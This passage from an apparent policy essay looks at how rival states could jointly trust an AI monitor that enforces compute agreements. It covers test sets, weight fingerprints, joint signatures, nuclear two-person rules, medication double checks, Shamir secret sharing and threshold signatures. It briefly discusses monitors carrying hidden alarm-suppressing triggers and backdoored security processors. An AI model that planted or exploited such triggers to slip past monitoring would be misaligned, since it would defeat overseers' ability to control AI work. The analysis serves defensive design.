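*An agreed test set* comes first. The parties stage some breaches, record the logs, add logs from innocent work, and release an update only if it classifies enough of these cases correctly. Each bloc should keep some of its cases secret so that the engineers can't train the monitor to pass. The parties could do all this today. If the monitor raises no false alarm in 300 representative innocent cases, they can be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below 1%. But a monitor with a hidden trigger, such as a pattern of traffic that makes it raise no alarm, might pass the test unless one of the cases included that trigger.

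*A reproducible build* lets each party compile the monitor's source code separately and check that everyone gets an identical file. Open-source projects already do this, and it would work for the monitor's ordinary software. The weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are much harder to verify. Checking them directly would mean repeating the training, which is expensive and rarely gives identical results on large clusters. Ansari describes an alternative, proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves snapshots of the weights and a checker replays some of the training between them. Ansari considers this plausible but says it still needs research.

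*A fingerprint of the weights* is a short code, or hash, calculated from the file that stores them. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Parties can already calculate it with free software. The fingerprint should also cover the monitor's written instructions and alarm level, since changing either could alter its verdicts even if the weights stay the same.

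The next step is a *joint signature*, in which each party signs the fingerprint with its own cryptographic key. The monitor's computer installs only a version with enough signatures. Ordinary servers can already do this. *Part II* of the series on tamper-resistant chips (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes the same principle for the rules that govern AI chips and describes two features of existing devices that would help. Secure boot blocks firmware (low-level software) that the manufacturer has not signed, and rollback protection prevents anyone from reinstalling an older version with known weaknesses. However, an attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat secure boot with a precisely timed voltage pulse.

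*Proof that the approved version is running* is the least mature step. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that can record which software the chip has loaded and sign a report of it. Cloud companies use this technology commercially, but Ansari judges that it needs more research before it could resist a state with physical access to the chip. MIRI has similar doubts. Ansari also cites research in which the technology worked only for jobs on a single GPU, which would rule out a monitor too large for one chip.

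Until the hardware improves, the parties could guard the monitor's computer together. Each could also run its own copy of the approved weights on a sample of the monitor's inputs and compare the results with the monitor's verdicts. A systematic difference would suggest that someone had replaced the running model or altered its instructions.

Joint approval slows repairs to the monitor. If engineers discover a new way to evade it, that method will keep working until enough parties have tested and signed the update. A party that benefits from the flaw could delay its signature.

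### Two processors that must agree

Blocs that are unwilling to collaborate could duplicate the hardware instead. Aarne and Petrie consider AI chips that each have a security processor, which checks what the chip is doing and can restrict it. In their redundant design, two blocs each design and manufacture a security processor to the same specification. Everything passes through both processors, and the device locks down if their outputs differ.

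A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had a matching one. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie think buyers could tolerate the extra expense if it raised the cost of security from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. But both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

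The design makes it hard for one bloc to secretly permit a forbidden computation, but it also lets either bloc easily stop a lawful one. A bloc could build its processor to give a wrong output when it receives a hidden signal. The two processors' outputs would then differ, and the device would lock. Either bloc could therefore shut down its rival's chips on its own, as under a 1-of-2 rule. Investigators might later work out which processor had departed from the specification. That risk would discourage casual use of the signal, but it would be less of a deterrent to a bloc that needed to disable its rival's data centres only once, in a crisis.

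The comparison works because two correct processors produce identical outputs, which two separately trained AI monitors would not. With the error rates used above and independent errors, the monitors would disagree on about 18% of breaches and 2% of innocent cases, far too often for an automatic lock. The blocs could instead run one jointly approved monitor on two machines, one from each bloc. A mismatch would then point to tampering or a hardware fault, but a flaw in the shared weights would cause the same error on both machines, so the comparison would miss it.

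### Precedents from warhead verification

Nuclear inspectors have also needed measuring equipment that rivals could all trust. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, worked on the Trilateral Initiative. It aimed to let the IAEA verify that material removed from the two countries' weapons programmes did not return to them. The host country feared that a radiation detector would reveal how its warheads worked, while the inspectors feared that the host might rig the detector.

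Their solution was an information barrier. The detector and its computer sit inside a closed system that compares the measurements with agreed thresholds, such as a threshold for the mass of plutonium, and shows only a green or red light. The host can check that nothing else gets out, and the inspectors can test the equipment on material whose properties they know. The three parties also drafted a model agreement, but neither government put it into force.

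The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began working on the problem in 2007 through the UK–Norway Initiative. Their engineers jointly designed an information barrier and kept its electronics simple enough for both sides to examine. They also explored letting inspectors choose units at random, some to use and others to take apart, so that a host who had rigged a few units could not know which ones the inspectors would open. In their exercises, Norway played the nuclear-armed state, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium.

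Aarne and Petrie propose similar random checks for AI chips. If inspectors thoroughly examined one finished device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one compromised device from a batch that contained 1,000 of them.

An AI monitor would be much harder to examine than a warhead detector. The detector compares a few physical quantities with fixed thresholds, and engineers can trace how each component affects the result. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model, and opening a copy of the monitor would reveal only the same unreadable weights. The precedents therefore favour using electricity meters and traffic counters that each party can take apart, where these are good enough. They also favour having people check the AI monitor's findings against the readings from these devices before anyone suspends a licence.

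## Two-person rules for the staff who run the system

Even when several parties jointly control the AI monitor, a few employees still type the commands. In the invented case, one of these employees suspended the data centre's licence after the officials authorised it. The same employee could have suspended the licence of a company the officials never discussed, or deleted the monitor's alarm before anyone else saw it.

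A *two-person rule* guards against this. Two authorised people must take part in the act, and each must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong step by the other and be unable to complete it alone. An engineer does not satisfy the rule if the security guard watching her type cannot follow what is on her screen, or if her colleague has simply lent her his password.

A second signature given after a command has run is a weaker safeguard than one required beforehand. A manager who reviews the week's commands every Friday can discover a wrongful suspension and have it reversed, but the company's chips may already have been off for four days. The prospect of review may also deter misuse. If an employee copied a company's trade secrets, or silenced an alarm until a training run had finished, the review would come too late to repair the damage.

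### Two-person teams and code locks for nuclear weapons

The United States has long used two-person rules for nuclear weapons, as part of its answer to the always/never dilemma. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people at any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. They must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task.

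The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out who may form a two-person team. Both members need training, a certificate of personal reliability and knowledge of the task's safety requirements. Two people with provisional certificates cannot work as a pair, and the guard who controls entry to a restricted area cannot pair up with someone inside it. If one member starts a wrong procedure, the other must act immediately to stop it. The Air Force counts any opportunity for a lone person to tamper with a weapon as a violation, even if they do not tamper with it.

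The two-person rule depends on one member's willingness to stop the other, because tampering is still physically possible with both present. A code lock adds a physical obstacle. The *permissive action link*, a lock inside the weapon, keeps the arming circuit from working until someone enters the right code, so soldiers can guard, move and maintain a weapon they cannot use. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), the locks were originally meant to prevent unauthorised use by allies, but they also protect against terrorists and rogue American troops.

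The Department of Defense claims only that these locks delay a deliberate unauthorised detonation. It defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, not guaranteeing that it will not occur.

### How Minuteman crews check one another

Two-person crews in underground launch centres control the Minuteman missiles, the land-based part of the American nuclear force. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at one centre, now a historic site. After verifying a launch order, the two officers each put a key in their own console and turned the keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. A launch also required a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

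Other crews could also intervene. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) required at least two launch centres to monitor each operational silo and be able to inhibit a launch from it. A crew that saw signs of a launch command without having received an authenticated order had to start inhibiting the launch immediately.

On their own, these safeguards would be dangerous in a war, because an enemy who destroyed most of the launch centres would leave the survivors without a second vote. The 1996 rules therefore put a timer on a lone vote, of at least 30 minutes on some missile systems and at least six hours on another, so that other centres had time to recognise the command and inhibit it. The timer makes sense only if a lone vote would eventually take effect when nobody objected. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* quotes an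 Air Force code controller as saying that one crew cannot launch alone, but that presumably describes normal conditions, when other crews are alive and watching.

The safeguards also changed with the level of alert. In peacetime, a centre that became the only one in control of its missiles had to erase its launch codes and keep only the code for inhibiting a launch, but at certain levels of readiness the crew could keep the launch codes. Wiese mentions two further protections against inaction. Several centres can together override one that tries to block an authorised launch, and an aircraft can launch the missiles if all the underground crews are compromised.

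| Feature of the Minuteman system | Failure it mainly guards against |
|---|---|
| Two keys that one person cannot turn | Unauthorised launch by one officer |
| Second vote from another crew | Unauthorised launch by both officers in a centre |
| Other centres' power to inhibit | Unauthorised launch by a whole crew |
| Timer on a lone vote | Failure to launch because the other crews are dead |
| Several centres' power to override one | Failure to launch because one crew obstructs the order |
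| Launch from an aircraft | Failure to launch because all the underground crews are compromised |

An enforcement agency that copied the two keys would also need the other half of the design, which is a way to carry out a valid order when one operator is ill, missing or obstructive.

Two officers who share a small room may not act independently. The committee that reviewed the Minuteman design for the U.S. Air Force had doubts about relying on the pair, and its *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) recommends a simple barrier to keep the officers from seeing each other during a launch. This would make it harder for one officer to threaten the other or take a cue from him. The committee also suggested studying whether more people should take part in critical functions, possibly from different locations.

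Pairs can also relax the rules together. One officer on a two-person missile crew may sleep on duty, but both must be awake when the launch centre's blast door is open. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that the Air Force punished both the crew commander and the deputy for breaking this rule in two cases, at bases in North Dakota and Montana. Neither lapse compromised the missiles' security, but the second officer had not prevented it.

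### Whether a second person catches mistakes

Hospitals have measured how often a second person notices an error, which rules and anecdotes do not show. They measured it because many of them require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it.

*Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. One observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower after a double check. Another had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient, with two errors planted by the researchers. Where hospital policy required a double check, 33% noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% where it did not, and 100% noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54%. With so few pairs, the results were statistically uncertain, and the two groups handled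 different drugs, which may have affected how careful the nurses were. The third good study measured only whether nurses followed the policy.

A larger, older trial, which the reviewers rated as fair, covered about 129,000 doses on three wards. Errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double checking, but researchers learned of some kinds of error only if staff reported them. Koyama and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient to say whether double checking reduces errors or harm.

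Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in one hospital. Westbrook had also worked on the 2020 review. The hospital's policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed one for 93.5% of these, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse had "primed" the second by sharing information that could influence the check, for example by reading out the expected dose.

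Where the policy required double-checking, it had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Nurses also chose to double-check about a quarter of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses than for the rest. They may have paid more attention to checks they thought worth making. The nurses and cases could also have differed in other ways, because the voluntary checks were not assigned at random.

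These results provide a lot of evidence about primed checks but very little about independent ones, because 36 independent checks are too few to evaluate. In the simulation that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses found both planted errors more often when they checked independently. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* defends judicious use of independent checks against the review's conclusion. That reading of the evidence seems fair, although the benefit remains unproven.

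Independence is hard to maintain in a busy workplace. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or weakened checks when they were interrupted, short of time, unable to find a colleague or convinced that the risk was low. Written reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems improved compliance in some hospitals, but few studies had evaluated them. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes the required second check as "performative at best". One nurse in the study asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts.

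The second person may check the right item and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* records 29 mistakes that a double check could have caught, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses' check had included the incorrect step.

### How a second person can lower vigilance

Koyama and colleagues list inattention, divided responsibility and deference to senior staff as possible reasons why double checks fail. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a study of nuclear security, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued more broadly that adding people can make a system less secure, although engineers often add backups to make systems more reliable. Each extra guard is another potential insider threat. Guards may also shirk because they expect their colleagues to deal with a threat, and managers may take greater risks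 because they trust the added protection.

Shirking can cancel the benefit of a second operator. Suppose an operator working alone misses 10% of improper commands. Two equally careful operators whose errors are independent would both miss the same improper command only 1% of the time. If each relaxes and misses 35%, both would miss it about 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35), which is worse than one careful operator. The pair does only as well as that one operator when each misses about 32%, the square root of 0.1.

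Sagan's argument shows that an agency cannot infer the value of a second operator from the first one's error rate. The agency has to test pairs at work, for instance by planting improper commands in their queue and counting how many they refuse. The argument does not show that the break-even point is common.

Hospital studies are a poor guide to deliberate abuse. A nurse who misreads a label wants her colleague to correct her, while an operator who wants to shut down a rival's data centre will hide his purpose, wait for a tired partner or look for an accomplice. A second person who approves whatever is on the screen would be even less useful against him than against an honest mistake. But the rule may deter people who would have acted alone and dare not ask a colleague to join them, an effect that can't be measured by counting drug errors.

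### Two-party authorisation at AI developers

AI companies already apply a related rule to their models' weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorisation for access to the weights among more than 100 security controls. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar requirement that more than one party approve access to storage containing model weights.

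Requiring approval for access is weaker than the full two-person rule if the employee can then work alone. Two colleagues may approve an engineer's access to the weights for a week and never see what she does with them. The nuclear standard would require a second qualified person to take part in each sensitive operation, such as copying the weights to another machine.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025 committed the company to controls against only "basic" insider risk, which it defined as risk from employees without access to the systems that process model weights. The security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or those working for a state, though two-party authorisation may still hinder them.

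Both companies were describing their own controls, and neither announcement cites an outside test of how well the approval rule works. An enforcement coalition would need better evidence before it relied on such a rule, including evidence of how often the second person refuses and whether an administrator can bypass the software that requires the second approval.

### Which enforcement acts need two people

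In an enforcement agency, the two-person rule should cover acts that can seriously harm an innocent company or conceal a real breach. An operator should need a partner to suspend or restore a licence, change the monitor's alarm level, copy confidential evidence out of the system or delete a log. Closing an alarm without further inquiry should also require a partner, because it looks like routine administration and is the easiest way to protect a guilty ally.

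A single operator can be allowed to send a company a written question or preserve a copy of its logs inside the system. These steps do little harm if they prove unnecessary, and an operator alone at night should be able to take them while waiting for a partner.

Adding more actions to the list would weaken the rule. In the hospital that Westbrook and colleagues studied, each double check took 6.4 minutes on average. At that pace, double-checking the weekly renewal of 1,000 data centre licences would take a second person 107 hours, nearly all of it spent confirming that nothing had changed. The operators would probably become as perfunctory as nurses checking a familiar dose. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving mandatory checks for higher-risk situations, and that advice also applies here. Delaying a single suspension by six minutes would make no difference when a training run lasts a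 week. Finding a qualified partner on a holiday could take much longer, so the agency would need operators on call.

The software can enforce some independence between the two operators. Each should open the officials' signed decision on their own screen and type in the site, the action and its duration without seeing what the other has entered. The system would send the command only if the entries match. This would catch a mistyped site number and prevent one operator from telling the other what to confirm. Both operators would still be reading the same decision, so they could not detect an error the officials made.

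Emergencies need their own rule, because an official who can suspend the two-person requirement by declaring an emergency has little reason to respect it. The U.S. Air Force let commanders deviate from its missile safety rules in an emergency, but they still could not launch without an authenticated order. An enforcement agency could let one person disconnect a compromised console or evacuate a control room, but still require two people for any command that stops a company's chips.

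### Who appoints the second person

A two-person rule within a single agency can protect it against a rogue employee, but offers little protection against its head. The nuclear rules were never meant to provide that protection. The Department of Defense aims to prevent the deliberate launch of a weapon except under emergency war orders or "when directed by competent authority". The two Minuteman officers checked that a launch order was genuine, but had no vote on whether it was wise. Only the president could authorise a launch.

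If the head of an enforcement agency orders the suspension of a political opponent's data centre, two operators who follow this model will confirm that the order came from the head and then carry it out. The agency could instead tell the operators to refuse any order without the officials' signed authorisation. But the head may have hired both operators and may control their pay, promotion and shifts.

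Control of the roster matters even if most operators are honest. Suppose the agency employs 20 operators, each of whom would independently carry out an improper order with probability 0.1. Two operators chosen at random would both comply only 1% of the time. But the head needs only two compliant people among the 20, and the probability that the agency has at least two is

1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.61.

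A head who knows the staff well enough to find them could therefore get the order carried out 61% of the time. If another body chooses the second operator at random from its own staff, and those operators are equally likely to comply, the head needs one willing operator inside the agency, and the operator chosen from outside must also be willing. The probability falls to (1 − 0.9²⁰) × 0.1, or about 9%.

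The second operator should therefore come from an institution that the head does not control and that sets the operator's pay and shifts. In a coalition of rival states, the two operators could come from different blocs. Both would need equal training and access to the evidence to understand a command well enough to recognise when it is wrong.

An outside operator can also obstruct justified enforcement. If a bloc's operator refuses to suspend an ally's licence, the officials' vote has no effect until someone replaces her. The Minuteman system lets other crews override one that blocks an authorised launch, and an enforcement agency could likewise pass a refused order to a new pair. But a head who can keep passing an improper order to new pairs will eventually find one that complies. The agency can reduce this risk by automatically sending the first pair's refusal and reasons to the officials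 and the next pair, and by letting the outside institution choose its own operator's replacement.

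## Split keys

An agency's software can require two operators for every suspension, but an administrator may be able to disable that requirement. A stricter design puts the check in the equipment that receives the command. For example, a data centre's chips could reject any command that lacks digital signatures from enough approvers, whoever sends it.

### How a machine accepts a signed order

A *digital signature* is a number that a signer calculates from a message and a large secret number called a *private key*. The signer publishes a matching *public key*. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but nobody knows a practical way to use it to forge one. The check fails if someone changes even one character of the message.

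Suppose a coalition signs the order "suspend site 14 for seven days". Each chip at the site stores the coalition's public key, checks the signature and stops if it is valid. The order can travel through the company's network, because the company can't change it without invalidating the signature. The company could still withhold the order, which is one reason to give chips licences that expire. The order also needs a serial number, or someone could send it again next month.

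Ansari describes a proposal to spread thousands of small circuits across an AI chip, each of which would check signed licences against public keys stored permanently in the chip. No working prototype exists.

The check shows only that someone used the private key. An official who holds the whole key therefore controls every chip that accepts it, no matter how many colleagues are supposed to agree first.

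### Shamir's secret sharing

Giving five officials a copy of the key would let each of them act alone. If the key were cut into five pieces instead, losing one piece would make the others useless, and each piece would reveal part of the key.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a puzzle about physical locks. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, the cabinet needs a lock that those five cannot open and the other six can. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

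Shamir's own solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point does not. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, and each holder receives a different point elsewhere on the line. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by that prime. Modulo 11, for example, 12 becomes 1 and −4 becomes 7.

Take the secret 7, three holders and a rule that any two can recover it. The person who sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 5:

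f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 11)

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 + 10 = 17 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 + 15 = 22 | 0 |

Holders 1 and 2 see that the line rises from 1 to 6 in one step, so its slope is 5. Going back one step from holder 1 gives the secret, 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Holders 2 and 3 find a slope of 0 − 6 = −6, which is also 5, and going back two steps from holder 2 gives 6 − 10 = −4, again 7. Holders 1 and 3 see that the line changes by −1, or 10, in two steps, so they also find a slope of 5 and a secret of 7.

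Without another share, Holder 2 knows only that the line passes through 6 at x = 2. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 3, because 0 + 2 × 3 = 6. If it were 1, the slope would be 8, because 1 + 2 × 8 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so Holder 2 can learn nothing about the secret from this share, even with unlimited computing power. Real schemes work the same way with primes dozens of digits long.

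For a threshold of k, the scheme replaces the line with a curve that takes at least k points to determine. A 3-of-5 rule uses a parabola. The key can still be recovered after any two shares are lost, and a thief who steals two of the remaining three learns nothing about the key.

Shamir also shows how to give some holders more weight. In his example of a company that needs three shares to sign a cheque, the president holds three, each vice-president two and each executive one. A coalition could likewise give its largest contributors more shares. But if k of the n shares are needed to act, a member with k could act alone, like the president, and a member with n − k + 1 could veto any action.

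### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shamir imagined that executives would insert cards carrying their shares into a signing machine. The machine would rebuild the key, sign the cheque and destroy its copy. It would store no secret between uses, so inspectors could examine it freely. But the whole key would briefly exist inside the machine, and anyone who had tampered with it could save a copy and use it from then on without the other holders.

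A *threshold signature* avoids this. Several holders jointly calculate a signature "without combining the private/secret key in any single place" (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, US National Institute of Standards and Technology). *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such method, based on the Schnorr signature, which is simple enough to work through with the shares above.

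Let the private key be 7 and the public key be 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. (With numbers this small anyone could work back from 13 to 7, but with full-sized numbers no ordinary computer can.) To sign an order, a lone signer would choose a random number r and publish R = 2ʳ modulo 23. A hash of R, the public key and the order then gives a number c. The signer calculates

z = r + c × 7 (mod 11)

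and sends R and z with the order. The chip accepts the order if 2ᶻ equals R × 13ᶜ modulo 23.

This formula uses the private key only in multiplication and addition, so two holders can each compute part of the sum. For holders 1 and 2, the secret is twice the first share minus the second, or 2 × 1 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Suppose they choose the random numbers 4 and 5, so that R = 2⁴⁺⁵ = 512, which is 6 modulo 23, and suppose c is 3.

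- Holder 1 sends 4 + 3 × 2 × 1 = 10.
- Holder 2 sends 5 − 3 × 6 = −13, which is 9 modulo 11.
- The sum is 19, or 8 modulo 11, so z = 8.

The chip calculates 2⁸ = 256 and 6 × 13³ = 13,182. Both equal 3 modulo 23, so it accepts the order. Nobody has calculated the number 7, and the random numbers have hidden each holder's share from the other.

FROST gives each holder two random numbers instead of one, to block a forgery attack on earlier designs. A coordinator chooses the participants, sends them the message and adds up their results. If any participant refuses or sends a faulty result, the run fails, and the coordinator can start again without that holder. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two obstructive officials could therefore spoil two runs but could not stop the other three from signing.

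### Which method suits an enforcement order

The chip cannot distinguish a FROST signature from one made by a single person. This is convenient for manufacturers, who need to store only one public key. But an innocent company whose chips have stopped could not tell from the order which of the five officials signed it, and all five could deny having done so.

In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, Boneh and Komlo contrast private threshold signatures, like this one, with accountable signatures, which identify every signer. In their example, a bank transfer needs approval from three of five executives. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the bank wants to know which three approved it.

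The simplest accountable method gives each approver a separate private key. The chip stores all five public keys and carries out an order only if it has at least three valid signatures. Bitcoin users already protect funds this way. According to Boneh and Komlo, the signature's length and the time needed to check it grow with the number of signers. This hardly matters for a suspension, since three signatures of a common type take up 192 bytes.

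| Method | Does the whole key ever exist in one place? | Does the signature show who signed? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing, with the key rebuilt for each use | Yes, at every use | No |
| Private threshold signature | Not if the holders create it jointly | No |
| Separate signatures | There is no common key | Yes |

Separate signatures are therefore better for suspensions, inspections and other orders that someone may later have to justify. But the record identifies only the keys, so an official may claim that a thief used hers. Each approver should be required to report a missing key at once.

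Naming the signers also exposes them to reprisals, for example if an official from a small state signs an order against a powerful neighbour. Boneh and Komlo propose a hybrid in which the public learns only that enough holders signed, while anyone with a secret tracing key can identify the signers. In a coalition, the tracing key would give its holder power to expose some signers and shield others, so the members could divide it among themselves.

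If the chips permanently store the public keys of approvers who sign separately, the coalition cannot replace an approver without replacing the chips. It could instead store one permanent public key on the chips and split the matching private key among several holders through a threshold scheme. The holders would use the private key only to sign the list of current approvers, whose separate signatures would then authorise everyday orders. But anyone who gathered enough shares of the private key could appoint new approvers, so that key would need the strongest protection in the system.

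### Creating the key together

A threshold scheme is only as trustworthy as the process that generates its key. If one engineer generates the key and hands out the shares, she may keep a copy of the key. Connolly and colleagues describe this "trusted dealer" arrangement in an appendix. They mention that the participants can generate the key jointly instead, but don't specify how.

In joint generation, each holder chooses a line and tells every other holder one point on it. Suppose the three holders choose 4 + 2x, 1 + x and 2 + 2x. Holder 1 adds the values of all three lines at x = 1, which are 6, 2 and 4, to get 12, or 1 modulo 11. The other two do the same at x = 2 and x = 3 and get 6 and 0. These are the shares of the line 7 + 5x, but no holder has seen the secret, 7. A dishonest holder could send inconsistent points, so practical versions include checks that let the others detect this.

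### Replacing and losing shares

A thief may steal one share this year and another the next, so Shamir recommends changing the shares often while keeping the secret the same. To do this, the holders add a random line that equals 0 at x = 0. Adding 8x to 7 + 5x gives 7 + 13x, or 7 + 2x, and the new shares are 9, 0 and 2. Someone who combined holder 1's old share, 1, with holder 2's new share, 0, would calculate the secret as 2 and get a useless key. The public key stays the same, so the chips need no update.

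Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, constructed the first accountable threshold signatures that allow this kind of replacement.

Regular replacement also guards against loss. Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of losing a share in any year, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, losing three shares makes the key unrecoverable. If the coalition checks every year and replaces missing shares, the chance of losing the key within five years is about 0.6%. If nobody checks, losses accumulate and the chance rises to 8%. Under a 5-of-5 rule, losing any one share destroys the key, and the chance of that in the first year is 23%.

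### Removing a holder

Expelling a member is harder than replacing a lost share. Shamir notes that a departing member's share disappears only when he makes it inaccessible even to himself. If the member is a state, no inspector can confirm that it has erased every copy of its share.

The other members can exclude someone by replacing their own shares and not giving him a new one. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the other four have enough shares to do this without his consent. His old share cannot be combined with the new ones, but it still works with other old shares. If two of the others secretly keep theirs, the three can continue to sign orders that every chip will accept. The only complete fix is to create a new key and have every chip stop trusting the old one.

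Under a 5-of-5 rule, four holders who want to expel the fifth don't have enough shares to make new ones without him. He can demand a concession for taking part in his own removal, and can block every other order in the meantime. This is another argument against unanimity, and it applies even if all five holders judge cases perfectly.

With separate signatures, the coalition can remove a holder's public key from the approved list, and nobody has to erase anything. But the rules for changing the list must not require that holder's signature, or he has the same veto.

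### Key ceremonies for the internet's root zone

The internet's domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, already depends on a key that no organisation may use alone. This key, called the root key signing key, is at the top of a chain of signatures that protects the system's answers against forgery. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, manages the key as part of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

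IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) keeps the whole key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can sign without releasing the key, instead of using threshold signatures. Three of seven "Crypto Officers" must supply credentials to activate it. The officers must come from separate organisations unaffiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. All the smart cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy publishes. Security therefore depends on physical access to the cards, which are stored in safe deposit boxes. The officers hold the physical keys to those boxes.

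IANA uses secret sharing for the backups. Seven outsiders hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and five must cooperate to rebuild the key. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

The policy also allows the root key to sign only one kind of record, the list of keys in use for the root zone, and no signature may be valid for more than 21 days. An enforcement coalition could go beyond written rules and program its signing devices to reject any message that is not in the form of a suspension or a restoration.

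IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that the officers usually meet four times a year, signing the working keys for a three-month period each time. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, an administrator follows a script while a witness records every deviation. Two people each open one of the two safes, an outside auditor attends, and a second administrator and witness ensure that nobody is alone in the ceremony room. IANA tries to have at least four officers present, one more than it needs.

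In February 2020, staff in El Segundo, California, found the day before a ceremony that they could not open one of the safes, as Davies (2020) explained in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*. A complete replica of the facility was available in Virginia. A locksmith spent two working days drilling through the safe's lock, The Register (2020) reported, and Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, set a new start about three days after the original one. IANA (2020) said in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* that the fault posed no risk to the key. The delay was harmless because IANA had scheduled the ceremony well before it needed the signatures.

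The pandemic caused a more serious problem two months later, because the officers could not travel. The ICANN board warned that parts of the internet could fail in July if too few people could gather (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause "high risk of widespread outages", ICANN says*). Four of the outside representatives sent their safe deposit keys to California, where staff acted as their surrogates (Digital Watch, 2020, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*). The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three, since nobody knew when the officers could next meet.

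This was a sensible response, and the public could watch it by live stream. But staff of the organisation the officers were supposed to check had used the officers' credentials, and the hardware could not detect the substitution. An enforcement coalition should decide in advance who may act as a surrogate, and should never choose the agency that issues the orders.

Ceremonies are also slow. IANA commits to being able to hold one at 30 days' notice, but the training run in the invented case would have ended more than three weeks before then. A coalition could use ceremonies for rare acts, such as creating the permanent key or changing the list of approvers. Everyday orders need approvers who can sign from their own offices within hours.

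### NIST's work on threshold schemes

Threshold signatures are less settled than the methods IANA uses. The FROST specification represents the consensus of a research group and is not an internet standard. NIST still lists its 2022 notes on threshold Schnorr signatures as a draft.

In their NIST call, Brandão and Peralta ask researchers to submit threshold schemes for public analysis, including methods for signing and for joint key generation. NIST wants schemes whose results an ordinary verifier will accept, so a chip maker would not need to know whether one person or five had signed. NIST aims to collect reference material that may inform later recommendations, but the call does not set a standard.

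By mid-October 2026, NIST had held three rounds of preview talks and listed 60 proposals. The next step was full submissions with specifications, open-source code and test results, but NIST had not confirmed the deadlines. A coalition could use threshold signatures today, but it would have no NIST standard to cite if members disagreed about which scheme to choose.

Splitting a Schnorr key may not protect chips that store the public key permanently, because a powerful enough quantum computer could work out the whole private key from the public one. At least three of the proposals split keys for ML-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST has standardised because it should resist such an attack.

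### Failures in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency firms have used multiple signatures to protect large sums, and their losses show how such systems fail under attack. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

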